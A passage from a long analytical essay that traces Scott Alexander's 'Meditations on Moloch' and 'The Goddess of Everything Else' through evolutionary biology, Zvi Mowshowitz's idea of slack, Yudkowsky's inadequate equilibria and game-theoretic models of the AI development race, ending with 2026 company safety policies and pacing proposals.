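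The goddess's galaxy has billions of beings, "every one different", so there is plenty for selection to work on. If nobody died and nobody had children, selection would stop, but then no one could fill the stars. Suppose that one colonist in a million still wants above all to multiply, that her descendants inherit this, and that her line grows 1 per cent faster per generation than the others. Her kind makes up half of the population after

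ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.01) ≈ 1,388 generations,

or about 42,000 years at thirty years each. Light takes longer than that to cross the galaxy, and the goddess has promised freedom until the end of all ages. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *The Goddess of Everything Else* noticed the difficulty from the wording alone. Spreading across countless stars sounded to him more like CONQUER than like everything else. He wondered whether the point was that humans are the first creatures to care about passing on their morals, so that the old drive now spreads something better. That is possible, but wanting to pass on one's morals does not guarantee that one's great-grandchildren will share them.

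Bodies are the best evidence of what victory over the Goddess of Cancer looks like, because they have been resisting her for more than 600 million years. They restrain their cells' ability to divide without limit rather than removing it. Cells repair their DNA, destroy themselves when the damage is too great, and stop dividing after a certain number of divisions, and immune cells kill many that fail to stop. Elephants have far more cells than people, and so more chances for one to become cancerous. They carry about twenty copies of TP53, a gene that helps trigger self-destruction, while people have one. Bourke describes a further defence, which the biologists H. Kern Reeve and Robert Jeanne proposed. As bodies grew, the cells that would become eggs and sperm separated early from the rest, possibly because all the other cells were, on average, most closely related to whichever line of cells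 had collected the fewest mutations.

A new body also starts from a single cell, so a tumour normally dies with its host. A few tumours have escaped this limit by spreading between animals. One has passed between dogs during mating for several thousand years, and another spreads among Tasmanian devils when they bite each other. Cancer still causes about one in six human deaths, so the body's old nature is far from gone. By analogy, a peaceful civilisation would still produce people who want to conquer, and would need to maintain the institutions that stop them.

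Alexander may have left room for this. In the goddess's last vision, "omnibenevolent angels" rule over the billions of beings. Angels with enough power could stop the fast-breeding colonists, and rewritten genomes could correct the drive before it spread, though the people would then owe their freedom to a government.

### The story against the essay

The angels bring the story close to the end of the 2014 essay, where Alexander placed his hopes in a gardener, but the two texts differ on how the world reaches that outcome.

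| | *Meditations on Moloch* | *The Goddess of Everything Else* | Can both be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What long competition does to shared values | Strips them away until none is left to trade | Yields more cooperation and beauty each time | Only about different competitors or periods |
| What happens to someone who disarms | A ruthless neighbour wins | The peaceful builder grows richer and stronger | Yes, in different wars |
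| Why good things exist | Luck, and restraints that will fail | They help their owners multiply | Yes, about different good things |
| How competition ends | A power above all competitors stops it | Its own products outgrow it | Only if the angels do the stopping |

The first row holds the real contradiction, because its two claims cannot both be true of competition in general. According to the essay, each new chance to trade a value for an advantage leaves less of what people care about. In the story, killing and multiplying add to what people care about with each new outburst, and the goddess tells the humans that the harder they follow her sister, the more tightly they will be bound to the goddess herself.

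Moloch and the Goddess of Everything Else can each describe part of what happens in the two groups of a hundred. Moloch is winning inside group A, where cooperators fall from 80 to 78.8 per cent and would keep falling, but the Goddess is winning across the two groups taken together. She needs a supply of groups that differ, so that the more cooperative ones can outgrow the rest. Alexander's rats had only one island, and the art they gave up brought their group no advantage.

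This explains why the goddess has nothing to offer in the last round, where Alexander has her announce that the work is done. She wins three times by offering a way to multiply faster than rivals, and no rivals are left once all the tribes have joined one civilisation. But the left claw does not need rivals, so the essay begins to apply where the story ends. A single worldwide group is like group A without group B, and it has to keep its cheats in check through rules and policing, as a bee colony does, or under some ruler.

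The story also explains how Elua survives without monsters to command, a question the essay left open. He makes his followers stronger, and most of his enemies don't notice. That would protect friendship, trust and fair dealing. It would do less for pursuits that help nobody compete, such as the rats' art, although the goddess's name implies that these are included too.

Survivorship bias also makes the Goddess's record look better than it should. Bourke points out that we can't study lineages that conflict drove to extinction. Anyone alive to tell such a story descends from an unbroken series of cells, bodies and tribes that held together, so they would see four victories in a row even if most cells, bodies and tribes had fallen apart.

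The goddess never resolves the conflict between species that the right claw starts in the first round. A reader on LessWrong called this a blind spot, because the plot narrows to one species that unites and dominates the others, when she could have sung about symbiosis or about humans who tend whole ecosystems. Alexander could have drawn on biology, since the cells of all animals and plants descend from a merger between a bacterium and an unrelated host microbe. The coral reef that blooms where the goddess dives into the sea is also a partnership, between animals and algae, though Alexander uses it only as scenery.

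### On stage and on film

The first commenter on Slate Star Codex called the story a transhumanist creation myth, one in which people can hope to outgrow their biology. The next said it was almost exactly the myth of the Gnostics, religious groups of late antiquity who believed that a lesser or hostile power had made the material world. A third, Troy, compared it with John Hick's *Evil and the God of Love*, a 1966 book on why God permits evil. Hick preferred the view that nature is good but unfinished and that creatures are saved by perfecting what they are, whereas in Alexander's story nature is bad and creatures are saved by leaving it behind. Another commenter, Deiseach, disliked any account that makes evil necessary, and wrote that bringing good out of evil differs from doing evil so that good may come. This complaint could apply to the goddess, since she tells her creatures to go on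 killing and her victory takes "long generations of suffering".

The story has since become part of Secular Solstice, a midwinter evening of songs and speeches that Raymond Arnold, a member of the rationalist community, started in New York in 2011. The script for two voices, Alexander's *The Goddess of Everything Else (Abridged)*, gives each reader the part of one goddess and divides the narration between them. The reader who plays the Goddess of Cancer also speaks the creatures' refusals. Whoever shortened the text cut the opening claim about good and evil, the passage about tumours, the line in which the new bodies outnumber the cells they left behind, and the promise to fulfil the animals' loyalty to their mother. These lines help explain why cooperation wins. Without them, the first victory looks more like a conversion by beautiful singing, which the creatures say cannot happen.

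Rational Animations, a YouTube channel, published a film of *The Goddess of Everything Else* on July 13, 2023. Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player who makes videos about Moloch, voices both goddesses, and Robert Miles, known for videos about AI safety, narrates. Evan Streb directed the animation. The Goddess of Cancer looks the same throughout, while her sister resembles a simple organism, then an animal, then a human being, then the stars. Many viewers singled this out for praise. One took the film as a rebuttal to people who excuse cruelty by saying that nature works that way. Although the Goddess of Everything Else declares final victory in the film, another viewer liked it because the goddesses' battle is endless, and a third thought people might never be rid of the need to kill and conquer but could reduce the suffering it causes.

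## 2017 to 2020: when competition destroys value and when it does not

In Alexander's essay, prolonged competition strips away the things people value, while in his story competition keeps adding to those things. Between 2017 and 2020, Yudkowsky, Mowshowitz and Alexander each published a text that helps readers judge which outcome to expect. They asked how much of the world's trouble comes from competition, how often competition is as fierce as the essay assumes, and who is competing with whom. None of them denied that the traps described in the 2014 essay exist.

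### Babies and soybean oil

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky examines when an outsider can hope to do better than the experts. His answer depends on why institutions fail, and the chapter "Moloch's Toolbox" gives three reasons. Decision-makers may gain nothing from a better outcome. Someone may know what is wrong but have no credible way to tell the decision-makers. Or a system may be stuck in a bad Nash equilibrium that several groups would have to leave together.

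His main case concerns babies born with too little working bowel to digest food, whom hospitals feed through a vein. The fat in this feed had come from soybean oil since 1961, and many of the babies suffered liver damage. In one trial, doctors switched 42 babies with damaged livers to fish oil, and 4 died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 18 of 49 babies on soybean oil. Yet in 2012 only one American hospital could supply the fish-oil version, and nobody could legally sell it across state lines.

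A large trial might have settled the matter, but the researchers running it would have earned little credit, because journals and universities reward discoveries more than confirmations. People who knew about the problem sounded like everyone else who demands urgent attention for a cause. Yudkowsky compares this to the used-car market, where a buyer who can't tell a good car worth $10,000 from a bad one may offer only $8,000. Owners of good cars then stop selling, so bad cars make up more of the market and offers fall further. Journals are an example of a bad equilibrium, because the best researchers publish in the famous ones to be noticed by hiring committees, which look there because that is where the best researchers publish.

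People can keep such an equilibrium in place without sharing the belief behind it. Yudkowsky imagines investors who think that successful founders have red hair. Suppose a $1 million stake in a young company will be worth $2 million if the company raises money again later, and nothing if it doesn't. An early investor may think hair colour is irrelevant, but if she expects later investors to care about it and gives a blonde founder a 40 per cent chance of raising more money, the stake is worth only $800,000 to her and she declines. The later investors may be making the same calculation about the investors after them.

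Unlike Alexander's rats, nobody in these examples gives up a value to survive. American hospitals compete for patients, but most don't publish their death rates, so they compete on location and a reassuring manner. More competition of that kind would produce more reassurance. Changing hospitals' incentives can help. A five-item checklist that included hand-washing cut infections from tubes in large veins by half or more, but hospitals were slow to adopt it. These infections later fell by 43 per cent nationwide, probably in part because a law tied federal payments to reducing them.

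Yudkowsky's example of the babies became less convincing when the American regulator approved the fish-oil product in July 2018, eight months after his book came out. The regulator also had some reason to be cautious, because the researchers had not randomly assigned the babies in the trial to the two oils, and those on fish oil received a smaller dose of fat. More generally, Yudkowsky's three reasons can accommodate almost any failure, and he admits that he uses sleight of hand to fit cognitive biases into the second. His scheme is much better at explaining why bad arrangements last than at predicting which ones people will fix.

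Genetics escaped a trap much like the one he describes for journals. Researchers used to look for schizophrenia genes by testing a few favoured candidates in small samples, and most of their findings failed to replicate. The field then adopted a far stricter significance threshold of 0.00000005, which is the usual 0.05 divided by a million to allow for about a million separate tests. Results that meet it in large samples replicate reliably.

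### Fifty cents of slack

Zvi Mowshowitz asked in 2019 why so much that people value has survived. He answered that "Meditations on Moloch" assumes perfect competition, which hardly ever exists. Economists use the term for a market with many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and exit, no transport costs, and full knowledge of prices. In such a market, competition forces the price down to the cost of making one more unit.

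Suppose a cup of coffee costs $3 to make, and all the stalls in town stand side by side and sell the same coffee. They all charge $3. An owner who pays her staff an extra 20 cents a cup must either lose 20 cents on each sale or charge $3.20 and sell nothing. Suppose instead that the next stall is ten minutes away and customers will pay 50 cents more to avoid the walk. She can charge $3.50, pay her staff the extra 20 cents, and have 30 cents a cup left for poetry readings. The 50 cents is her slack, Zvi's word for freedom from binding constraints.

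Zvi agrees that under perfect competition everything except the thing competed for would disappear. But in his next post, *Perfect Competition*, he reports that when he searched for an example of it, the top result was farmers' markets, which he had already picked as his example of highly imperfect competition. He also goes through Alexander's traps one at a time, and says that poison doesn't keep getting into the coffee, few employers pay the legal minimum, and foragers never quite died out.

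His remark that most military budgets stay at a reasonable share of the economy looks weaker now, since NATO's members agreed in 2025 to raise defence and related spending to 5 per cent of GDP by 2035. The list also shows only how things stood in 2019. It refutes the view that everything is already ruined, but Alexander had predicted a slow loss, which would still leave plenty of good things at that point.

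Zvi has a better argument about what happens under extreme pressure. People who can't spare anything stop having children, repairing bridges and defending norms. Eventually a shock arrives, the order collapses, and something with more slack replaces it. Companies go bankrupt in a similar way. He concludes that Elua benefits from disorder, and that the danger today is propping up institutions that ought to fail. But the collapse still harms the people who live through it, and recovery requires a healthier rival to take over. Zvi concedes that his argument may not hold in a static, technologically advanced future, and that it would not hold against a superintelligent machine. He and Alexander therefore disagree much more about the present than about the long-term outcome.

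Zvi goes too far when he expects wages to fall to subsistence at once in an imagined world where perfect competition governs everything. Perfect competition alone would not do this, because employers who compete for workers bid wages up to the value one more worker adds. That value is close to subsistence only if workers are extremely plentiful, as Bostrom's copyable minds would be.

### Managers with managers above and below

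Some competition is worse for the competitors than perfect competition. Zvi calls it "super-perfect" when they have paid to enter and leaving is expensive, as in a dollar auction. In his example, several ride-hailing companies spent heavily in the hope of dominating the market later. There were too many for all of them to succeed, so they sold rides at prices that couldn't cover their costs. He expected such markets to end with a few large firms. Uber lost $8.5 billion in 2019 and made its first annual operating profit in 2023, when it had few large rivals left in the United States.

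He applies the idea to middle managers, drawing on *Moral Mazes* (1988), the sociologist Robert Jackall's study of large American corporations. Superiors assume that everyone who reaches the middle of a tall hierarchy is competent, so ability no longer sets anyone apart. A manager who supervises managers and reports to a manager produces little measurable output. There are far more candidates than posts, and leaving means giving up years of investment. Managers are left to compete through visible sacrifice: longer hours, less family life and fewer scruples. According to a passage reproduced by HN Books, a collection of online comments about books, slack counts as evidence of imperfect commitment, and "holding anything back means losing even if undetected."

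Zvi suspects that people in such places give up what they value mainly so that others will notice, though he says he has not yet justified this claim. If he is right, the sacrifice resembles the degrees in Alexander's education example, and the company gains little from it.

Such a company can probably stay in business because it has little to fear from competitors. A restaurant with thin margins cannot afford five layers of people managing one another, but a firm with a dominant product can. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes bankruptcy as a slow outer test that constrains the faster, possibly misguided decisions made inside a firm. Where that test is weak, competition inside the firm can stray far from anything useful, so the company's slack is part of the reason its managers have none.

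Readers who had worked in large companies found the picture much too bleak, and some said that conditions varied widely between divisions of the same firm. One doubted that the intensity of competition was the cause and blamed the difficulty of measuring a manager's work. The example of orchestras supports this doubt. Hundreds of violinists may apply for one chair, but the judges can hear them play, often from behind a screen, so candidates gain no advantage merely from having sacrificed their family lives.

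### Three parts of an eye

Alexander took up Zvi's term in *Studies On Slack* (2020). He imagines a planet of blind animals that could evolve an eye only by acquiring three parts in order, each through rare mutations. An animal with all three would easily beat its rivals, but one or two parts alone are useless, and each part increases the animal's food needs by 1 per cent. If the less fit animal always died, no line would get past the first part. Biologists call this a fitness valley, a stretch of worse forms between a good form and a better one.

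Luck can carry a population across. In 1962 the geneticist Motoo Kimura derived the chance that a new mutation spreads to a whole population. For animals that copy themselves exactly, it is approximately

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)),

where N is the size of the population and s is the mutation's effect on the number of offspring. If needing 1 per cent more food means 1 per cent fewer offspring, s is −0.01.

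| Population | Chance for a harmless mutation | Chance for the first part of an eye |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.32% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 4 in 100 billion |

With ten animals in an isolated valley, chance largely decides which ones breed, and a 1 per cent handicap scarcely matters. The same handicap almost always causes the line to die out in a population of a thousand. But once a complete eye exists, it needs competition to spread. Alexander concludes that the best eyes evolve with some competition, but not total competition.

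The geneticist Sewall Wright had proposed in 1932 that populations cross valleys in small groups like this. Jerry Coyne, Nicholas Barton and Michael Turelli reviewed the evidence in 1997 and found few convincing cases in nature. Large populations can also cross in another way. A line whose members average 0.99 offspring each will eventually die out, but it will include 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 animals on average. If one birth in a million brings the second part of the eye, about one such line in 10,000 will get it before it dies out. Strong competition slows the crossing but prevents it only in Alexander's extreme case.

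Eyes on Earth did not need this help to evolve, because partial eyes were already useful in many ways, as Scientific American explains in reply to creationists. One reader of *Studies On Slack* based his objection on this fact. He argued that evolution can go in at least a hundred thousand directions at each step, so there are some 10^15 possible three-step sequences, and hardly any lead to an eye. In his view, the small benefits of partial eyes mattered because they guided evolution toward a full eye, and slack without such guidance would only produce more kinds of failure.

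The car industry, Alexander's main economic case, supports both of them. After the Second World War, Japan used tariffs to protect its carmakers from better American ones. This gave Toyota time to develop a more efficient way of building cars, and because American tariffs were low, it could sell them to Americans and force Detroit to learn from it. India also protected its carmakers for decades, and in 2014 one of them was still building the Ambassador, which was based on a British design from the 1950s. Japan's firms had to compete hard with one another at home and later abroad, while India's had slack but little competition.

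Research funding gives cleaner evidence. The economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) studied scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which supported them for years at a time and tolerated early failure. These scientists produced far more highly cited papers than equally accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants, but also more flops. However, the institute chooses its scientists very carefully. Bell Labs, another of Alexander's examples, also combined freedom with selection. According to a description that a reader posted, scientists whose work interested no one eventually had to return to mainstream work or leave.

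### Who can afford to compete less?

No animal or researcher can create slack alone, because rivals who keep competing will win. Alexander therefore looks for slack in nested competition, where a group that competes with other groups can impose rules on its members. Universities, for example, may grant tenure because scholars who don't have to publish every year do better work, which makes the university famous.

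For Alexander, this works only if the group has shared rules, a way to punish those who break them, and rivals with different rules. Cells in a body meet the first two conditions through their common genome and the immune system. Foxes have no shared rules, so they breed until the rabbits run out, and then starve. Alexander counts Wade's cannibal beetles as another failure, but a reader who checked the study found that some colonies had evolved slower development or laid fewer eggs. The beetles had no rules or punishment, so Alexander's conditions are stricter than they need to be. Selection between groups can favour restraint without rules or punishment if the groups differ enough.

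The same reader doubted the story about tenure. Universities had existed for centuries before tenure became common, and it spread largely because teachers organised to demand it. No university had to close for lack of it. Human groups can copy one another's rules, but they may adopt whatever looks successful or whatever their members can pressure them to accept.

Eddie Lampert, chief executive of the American department store chain Sears, introduced competition at the wrong level by making its departments trade with one another as if they were separate firms. One department had to pay another to market its products. Alexander follows a critical account that blames this for much of the company's decline. Sears went bankrupt in 2018, but many department stores were failing by then, and we can't tell from a single company how much the reorganisation contributed.

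### A condition for keeping a value

The three texts fit together in one inequality. Suppose that keeping some value costs a competitor c, and that customers or allies repay b of it. Those who drop the value pay a penalty f. The competitor who keeps it is then behind by c − b − f, and survives if she can afford to be that far behind. If her slack is m, the condition is

c − b ≤ m + f.

Suppose decent wages cost a coffee plantation 8 per cent of its revenue, and buyers who care about the pickers bring back 3 per cent. The plantation is then 5 points behind rivals that pay less. If it can survive being no more than 2 points behind, it has to cut wages or close. A law that costs low-paying plantations 4 per cent of their revenue reduces the gap to 1 point, so the plantation can keep paying decent wages.

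Zvi's argument is mainly about m, which shrinks as competition intensifies. Yudkowsky's hospitals have a low b, since patients cannot reward a survival rate they never see. A higher level, such as a state or a profession, has to impose the penalty f, since the plantation can't impose it on its rivals. In evolution, handicaps smaller than about 1/N affect who breeds less than chance does, so small populations have a larger m. Without luck, m is zero, as it was for the artists on Alexander's island.

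Moloch is the case in which b, m and f are all close to zero. Each of the four restraints in the 2014 essay raises one of them: excess resources raise m, physical limits and the need to please customers raise b, and coordination raises f. The Goddess of Everything Else works through b and f, by making cooperation advantageous and by favouring groups that restrain their cheats. Alexander makes this connection himself in *Studies On Slack*, where the Goddess of Cancer stands for competition within the group and her sister for competition between groups. He also contrasts Moloch, as total competition, with Slack, as its total absence. *Meditations on Moloch* is mostly about how fierce competition is, while "The Goddess of Everything Else" is mostly about the level at which it occurs.

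Adding an outer level of competition does not guarantee a good result, because competition at that level can also be too intense or reward the wrong thing. Alexander illustrates this with the computer game *Civilization*. Neighbouring Rome and China attack each other with axes from the beginning, while the Aztecs across the ocean build cities and libraries and later conquer them both. If Rome and China foresee this, they have a reason to make peace. But if the Aztecs could arrive next turn, building libraries would be fatal even if Rome and China were at peace. What the competition rewards also matters, since hospitals that compete on reassurance will develop rules that are excellent for reassuring people.

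A reader of *Studies On Slack* complained that the concept can explain anything, because its users can always find too much slack, too little, or the wrong amount at the wrong time. The inequality has the same weakness if people estimate m only after they know who survived. Kimura's formula avoids this problem because biologists can count a population in advance. Estimating slack in advance is much harder for companies. Judging by its 2019 accounts, Uber seemed to have no slack at all, but its investors were willing to cover its losses for years.

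## 2013 to 2026: Moloch as a name for the AI race

In Alexander's essay, a superintelligent machine is the power that might end competition. Within ten years, many of his readers were using the name Moloch for the competition to build that machine. An AI race, in this sense, is a competition in which developers or states give up some safety to move faster. Researchers began to model such races in 2013, a year before the essay, and their models help to show when the name fits.

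### How the name spread

An early use of the name outside AI was MolochDAO, a fund on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum that the programmer Ameen Soleimani and several colleagues launched in 2019. Companies that built products on Ethereum all wanted better shared software, but each preferred to let the others pay for it. Members of the fund paid into a common pool and voted on grants. A member who disliked a grant could "ragequit" before the money went out and take back her share of the pool. This made joining less risky, since a majority couldn't spend her money against her will, but companies that never joined still got the software free. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin was an early backer.

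Liv Boeree, who later voiced both goddesses in the film of Alexander's story, brought the name to a wider audience. Her 2023 TED talk on competition in AI starts with photo filters. Someone who posts a flattering filtered picture gets more attention, so others use filters too, until everyone has to keep up with faces that don't exist. She applies the same reasoning to AI companies that cut corners to release products first. Daniel Schmachtenberger, a speaker and writer on global catastrophes, discussed Moloch with her at length that year. He argued that AI would also speed up races already under way, because companies and armies would use it to pursue their existing goals.

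In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose president is the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter. It called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. A month after signing it, Tegmark told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Moloch was responsible for the pace of AI development. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), an interview study of people who had signed the letter, discusses his remark. It opens with lines from "Howl" and credits Ginsberg with the idea that Moloch is in control when competitive pressures combine dangerously, though this is really Alexander's reading of the poem.

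Struckman and Kupiec wrote the study for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and it was not peer-reviewed. They emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none of them had expected a pause. Most did not share the fear of an apocalypse expressed in the letter, and one, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". All of them thought development was going too fast, and they had signed to give developers an excuse for caution, to prompt regulators to act, or to get the public's attention.

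Only Tegmark used the name Moloch, but some of the others described something similar. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, thought that the companies didn't want to destroy the world but were unlikely to pause because they didn't trust one another to do the same. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, instead thought that nobody with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to deliver artificial general intelligence would let a group of ethicists get in the way. Someone who races for glory is not in Alexander's kind of trap, because he would still want to win if he could trust his rivals to stop. The sample is small and includes only people who signed a letter about an "out-of-control race", so it cannot show which motive is more common among developers.

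People have also used the name as an excuse for joining the race. In a 2025 post that *Plan 1 and Plan 2* quotes and criticises, Tegmark listed "Molloch", along with capitalism, China and a lack of regulation, among the reasons people give for calling superintelligence inevitable. These people conclude that their own company or country should build it first.

### Teams, enmity and information

Before Stuart Armstrong replied to the essay in 2014, he, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had modelled an AI race in "Racing to the Precipice" (2013). In the model, each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and the probability of avoiding disaster equals that team's s.

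A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all of them choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount δ raises its chance of winning by δ/μ, whatever the number of teams. Winning in place of a rival is worth es, so the team gains esδ/μ. It also gives up δ of safety in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have a probability of 1/n. Gain and loss balance when

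s = μ/(ne),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. If each team knows its own capability but nobody else's, it chooses s = c/(1 + e(n − 1)), again up to a maximum of 1. For μ = 1, these formulas give the following risks of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% |
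| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams, more enmity and more information all raise the risk in this table. A team that knows it is weak gambles on low safety, and stronger teams have to allow for this. If all capabilities are public and enmity is complete, the leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead over the runner-up. That lead averages 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five, so the risks are again 67 and 83 per cent.

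Adding a team can lower the risk. If each team knows its own capability and enmity is only 0.1, going from two teams to three lowers the risk from 39.4 to 37.5 per cent, because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two and so has more room for safety precautions. The risk also depends on the range of capabilities, μ. When μ = 2, two hostile teams that know nothing about their capabilities choose full safety, because skimping adds too little to their chance of winning.

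Unlike the values in Alexander's argument, safety in this model usually settles above zero, because the winning team also faces the danger from its own machine. But the model treats disaster as no worse than a hated rival's victory, so it leaves out anyone who would rather lose the race than see the world end.

### When fear changes the game

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which disaster can be far worse than losing. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. In the model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that pauses builds a safe machine, while one built by a state that races has a 15 per cent chance of causing disaster, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

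A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a disaster −C to both states. W is the winner's advantage, and at W = 1 the winner takes everything. If s is a state's own safety and s′ its rival's, each 1 for pausing or 0.85 for racing, the state can expect

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C].

If two equally capable states with W = 1 make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 82 per cent at the lower of the paper's two illustrated levels of technological uncertainty. In the first case, a disaster would be as bad as a safe win would be good, so C = 1.

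| C = 1 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.06, 0.57 |
| A races | 0.57, 0.06 | 0.28, 0.28 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, with racing as the defection. Now suppose that a disaster would be four times as bad.

| C = 4 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.31, 0.20 |
| A races | 0.20, −0.31 | −0.18, −0.18 |

If B pauses, A now does better to pause as well. If B races, A should still race, because pausing alone leaves it with most of the danger and little chance of winning. This is a coordination game with two equilibria, which Roussel and colleagues call Trust. For equal states, it applies when C is between about 1.6 and about 8.9. Above that, pausing is best whatever the other state does. As fear of disaster grows, a state therefore loses its reason to race against a rival that pauses long before it loses its reason to race against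 one that races. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman had already argued in 2025 that the race was a problem of trust.

A smaller prize helps too. If W is 0.7 instead of 1, a mutual pause becomes stable at a C of about 0.8.

When both states "pause" in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence, but without any risk. This is closer to slow, perfectly careful development than to a ban, and it makes the mutual pause look more attractive than a real one might be.

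The states must also agree about the danger. Suppose A puts C at 4 and B puts it at 1. B will race whatever A does, so A does best to race too and could not rely on B's promise to pause. A must convince B of the danger before a treaty can work. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs for future work, but argue that perceived danger is rising, citing petitions, polls and government summits from 2023 onwards. This is good evidence about researchers and voters, but weaker evidence about the few people who would decide whether a state pauses.

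Ali Dasdan, a technology consultant, reaches a much darker conclusion. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, lists five conditions for what he calls a structural tragedy:

1. There are many independent actors.
2. Each chooses between two options, one of which harms the others.
3. The harmful option pays better for each actor whatever the others do.
4. All would be better off if everyone refrained.
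5. Agreements are hard to enforce.

He finds that AI development meets all five, and that coordination is harder than it was for nuclear weapons. His evidence includes the drone war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on such weapons.

The third condition is in doubt because it fails in the second table. Drones are a poor test of it because a drone harms the enemy and spares the side that launches it, while a machine that nobody can control also threatens its maker. Dasdan also applies the conditions loosely. He counts bank runs among his confirming cases, but the standard model of a bank run is a coordination game, in which a depositor has no reason to withdraw her money if she expects the others to leave theirs in. Deposit insurance has largely solved that problem.

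Experts on AI take the race seriously but don't treat it as hopeless. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. Competitive dynamics scored 3.49 on a severity scale from 1 to 5, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest score. The experts put the chance that this competition would cause catastrophic harm within five years at 16.6 per cent (confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6) if companies and governments carried on as before.

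"Catastrophic" covers a wide range here, including more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina alone did about $125 billion of damage. The experts also considered a scenario with pragmatic safety measures in place, and five risks still had a chance above 10 per cent. Competitive dynamics was not among them, which suggests that the experts expect ordinary measures to work against racing. But the scenario assumes that somebody has adopted the measures, and a race might discourage everyone from doing so.

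### Pauses and pacing in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI already had a similar clause. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that in 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had actually changed and publicly announce that it was relaxing its requirements.

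In both cases a company gives up a safeguard because a competitor might do without it, as one would expect from Alexander's essay. The change is also close to the best strategy in Roussel and colleagues' model. In that model, a state that is level with a racing rival should pause alone only if it estimates C to be above 8.9. If it is far enough ahead to have an 88 per cent chance of winning an even contest, it should pause once C is above about 1.4. The weakness of such a rule is that the company itself decides whether its lead is significant.

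Companies did sometimes stop on their own. Rodriguez recounts that OpenAI found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A company with a strong product and plenty of investors' money has some slack, but OpenAI either did not have enough to wait for a clear answer or chose not to use it.

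In July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which had more than 1,300 signatories according to *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (Shapira, 2026). The signatures would make no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, because they do not change what a company gains by racing. They can matter in a game of trust because they show people how many others share their opinion, as in Timur Kuran's account of revolutions.

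Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used nearly the same phrase for his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the three steps he proposes. First, every leading laboratory would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, laboratories in democratic countries would agree on limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to coordinate with China, starting with a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and extending to a full pause at the highest of four levels.

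The second step needs an antitrust exemption, because the rules against price fixing also hinder firms from agreeing to slow down. Anthropic could take the first step alone and committed to doing so, and OpenAI promised to match it. By November OpenAI had a scheme that Zvi, in *AI #195*, called "somewhat embedded evaluators".

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within two days. Within three days, President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Alexander's Moloch applies only when all the competitors would prefer the cooperative outcome. The chief executives said they would, though saying so is easy. Trump, who also said "Whoever wins AI, wins", put W near its maximum and C very low. He and Amodei disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much winning is worth, and a pact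 between them would not settle that disagreement.

A columnist in The New Indian Express also finds a tension in Amodei's plan, since he wants the United States both to slow down and to widen its lead over China through export controls on chips. In Roussel and colleagues' model, this corresponds to Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard keeps racing. The columnist objects that a laggard stops when it becomes more afraid of disaster, not when it loses its chips.

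This is correct, but it leaves out that a bigger lead also lowers the risk of disaster. If the leader pauses when it would have an 88 per cent chance of winning an even contest, a laggard that keeps racing wins 38 per cent of the time, and the risk of disaster is 5.7 per cent. If the lead grows until that chance is above 99 per cent, the laggard wins only 3 per cent of the time and the risk falls to 0.4 per cent. The bigger lead makes the laggard slightly less willing to stop, but whether it stops matters much less. The model doesn't include other things a desperate laggard might do, such as stealing the leader's work or sabotaging its data centres.

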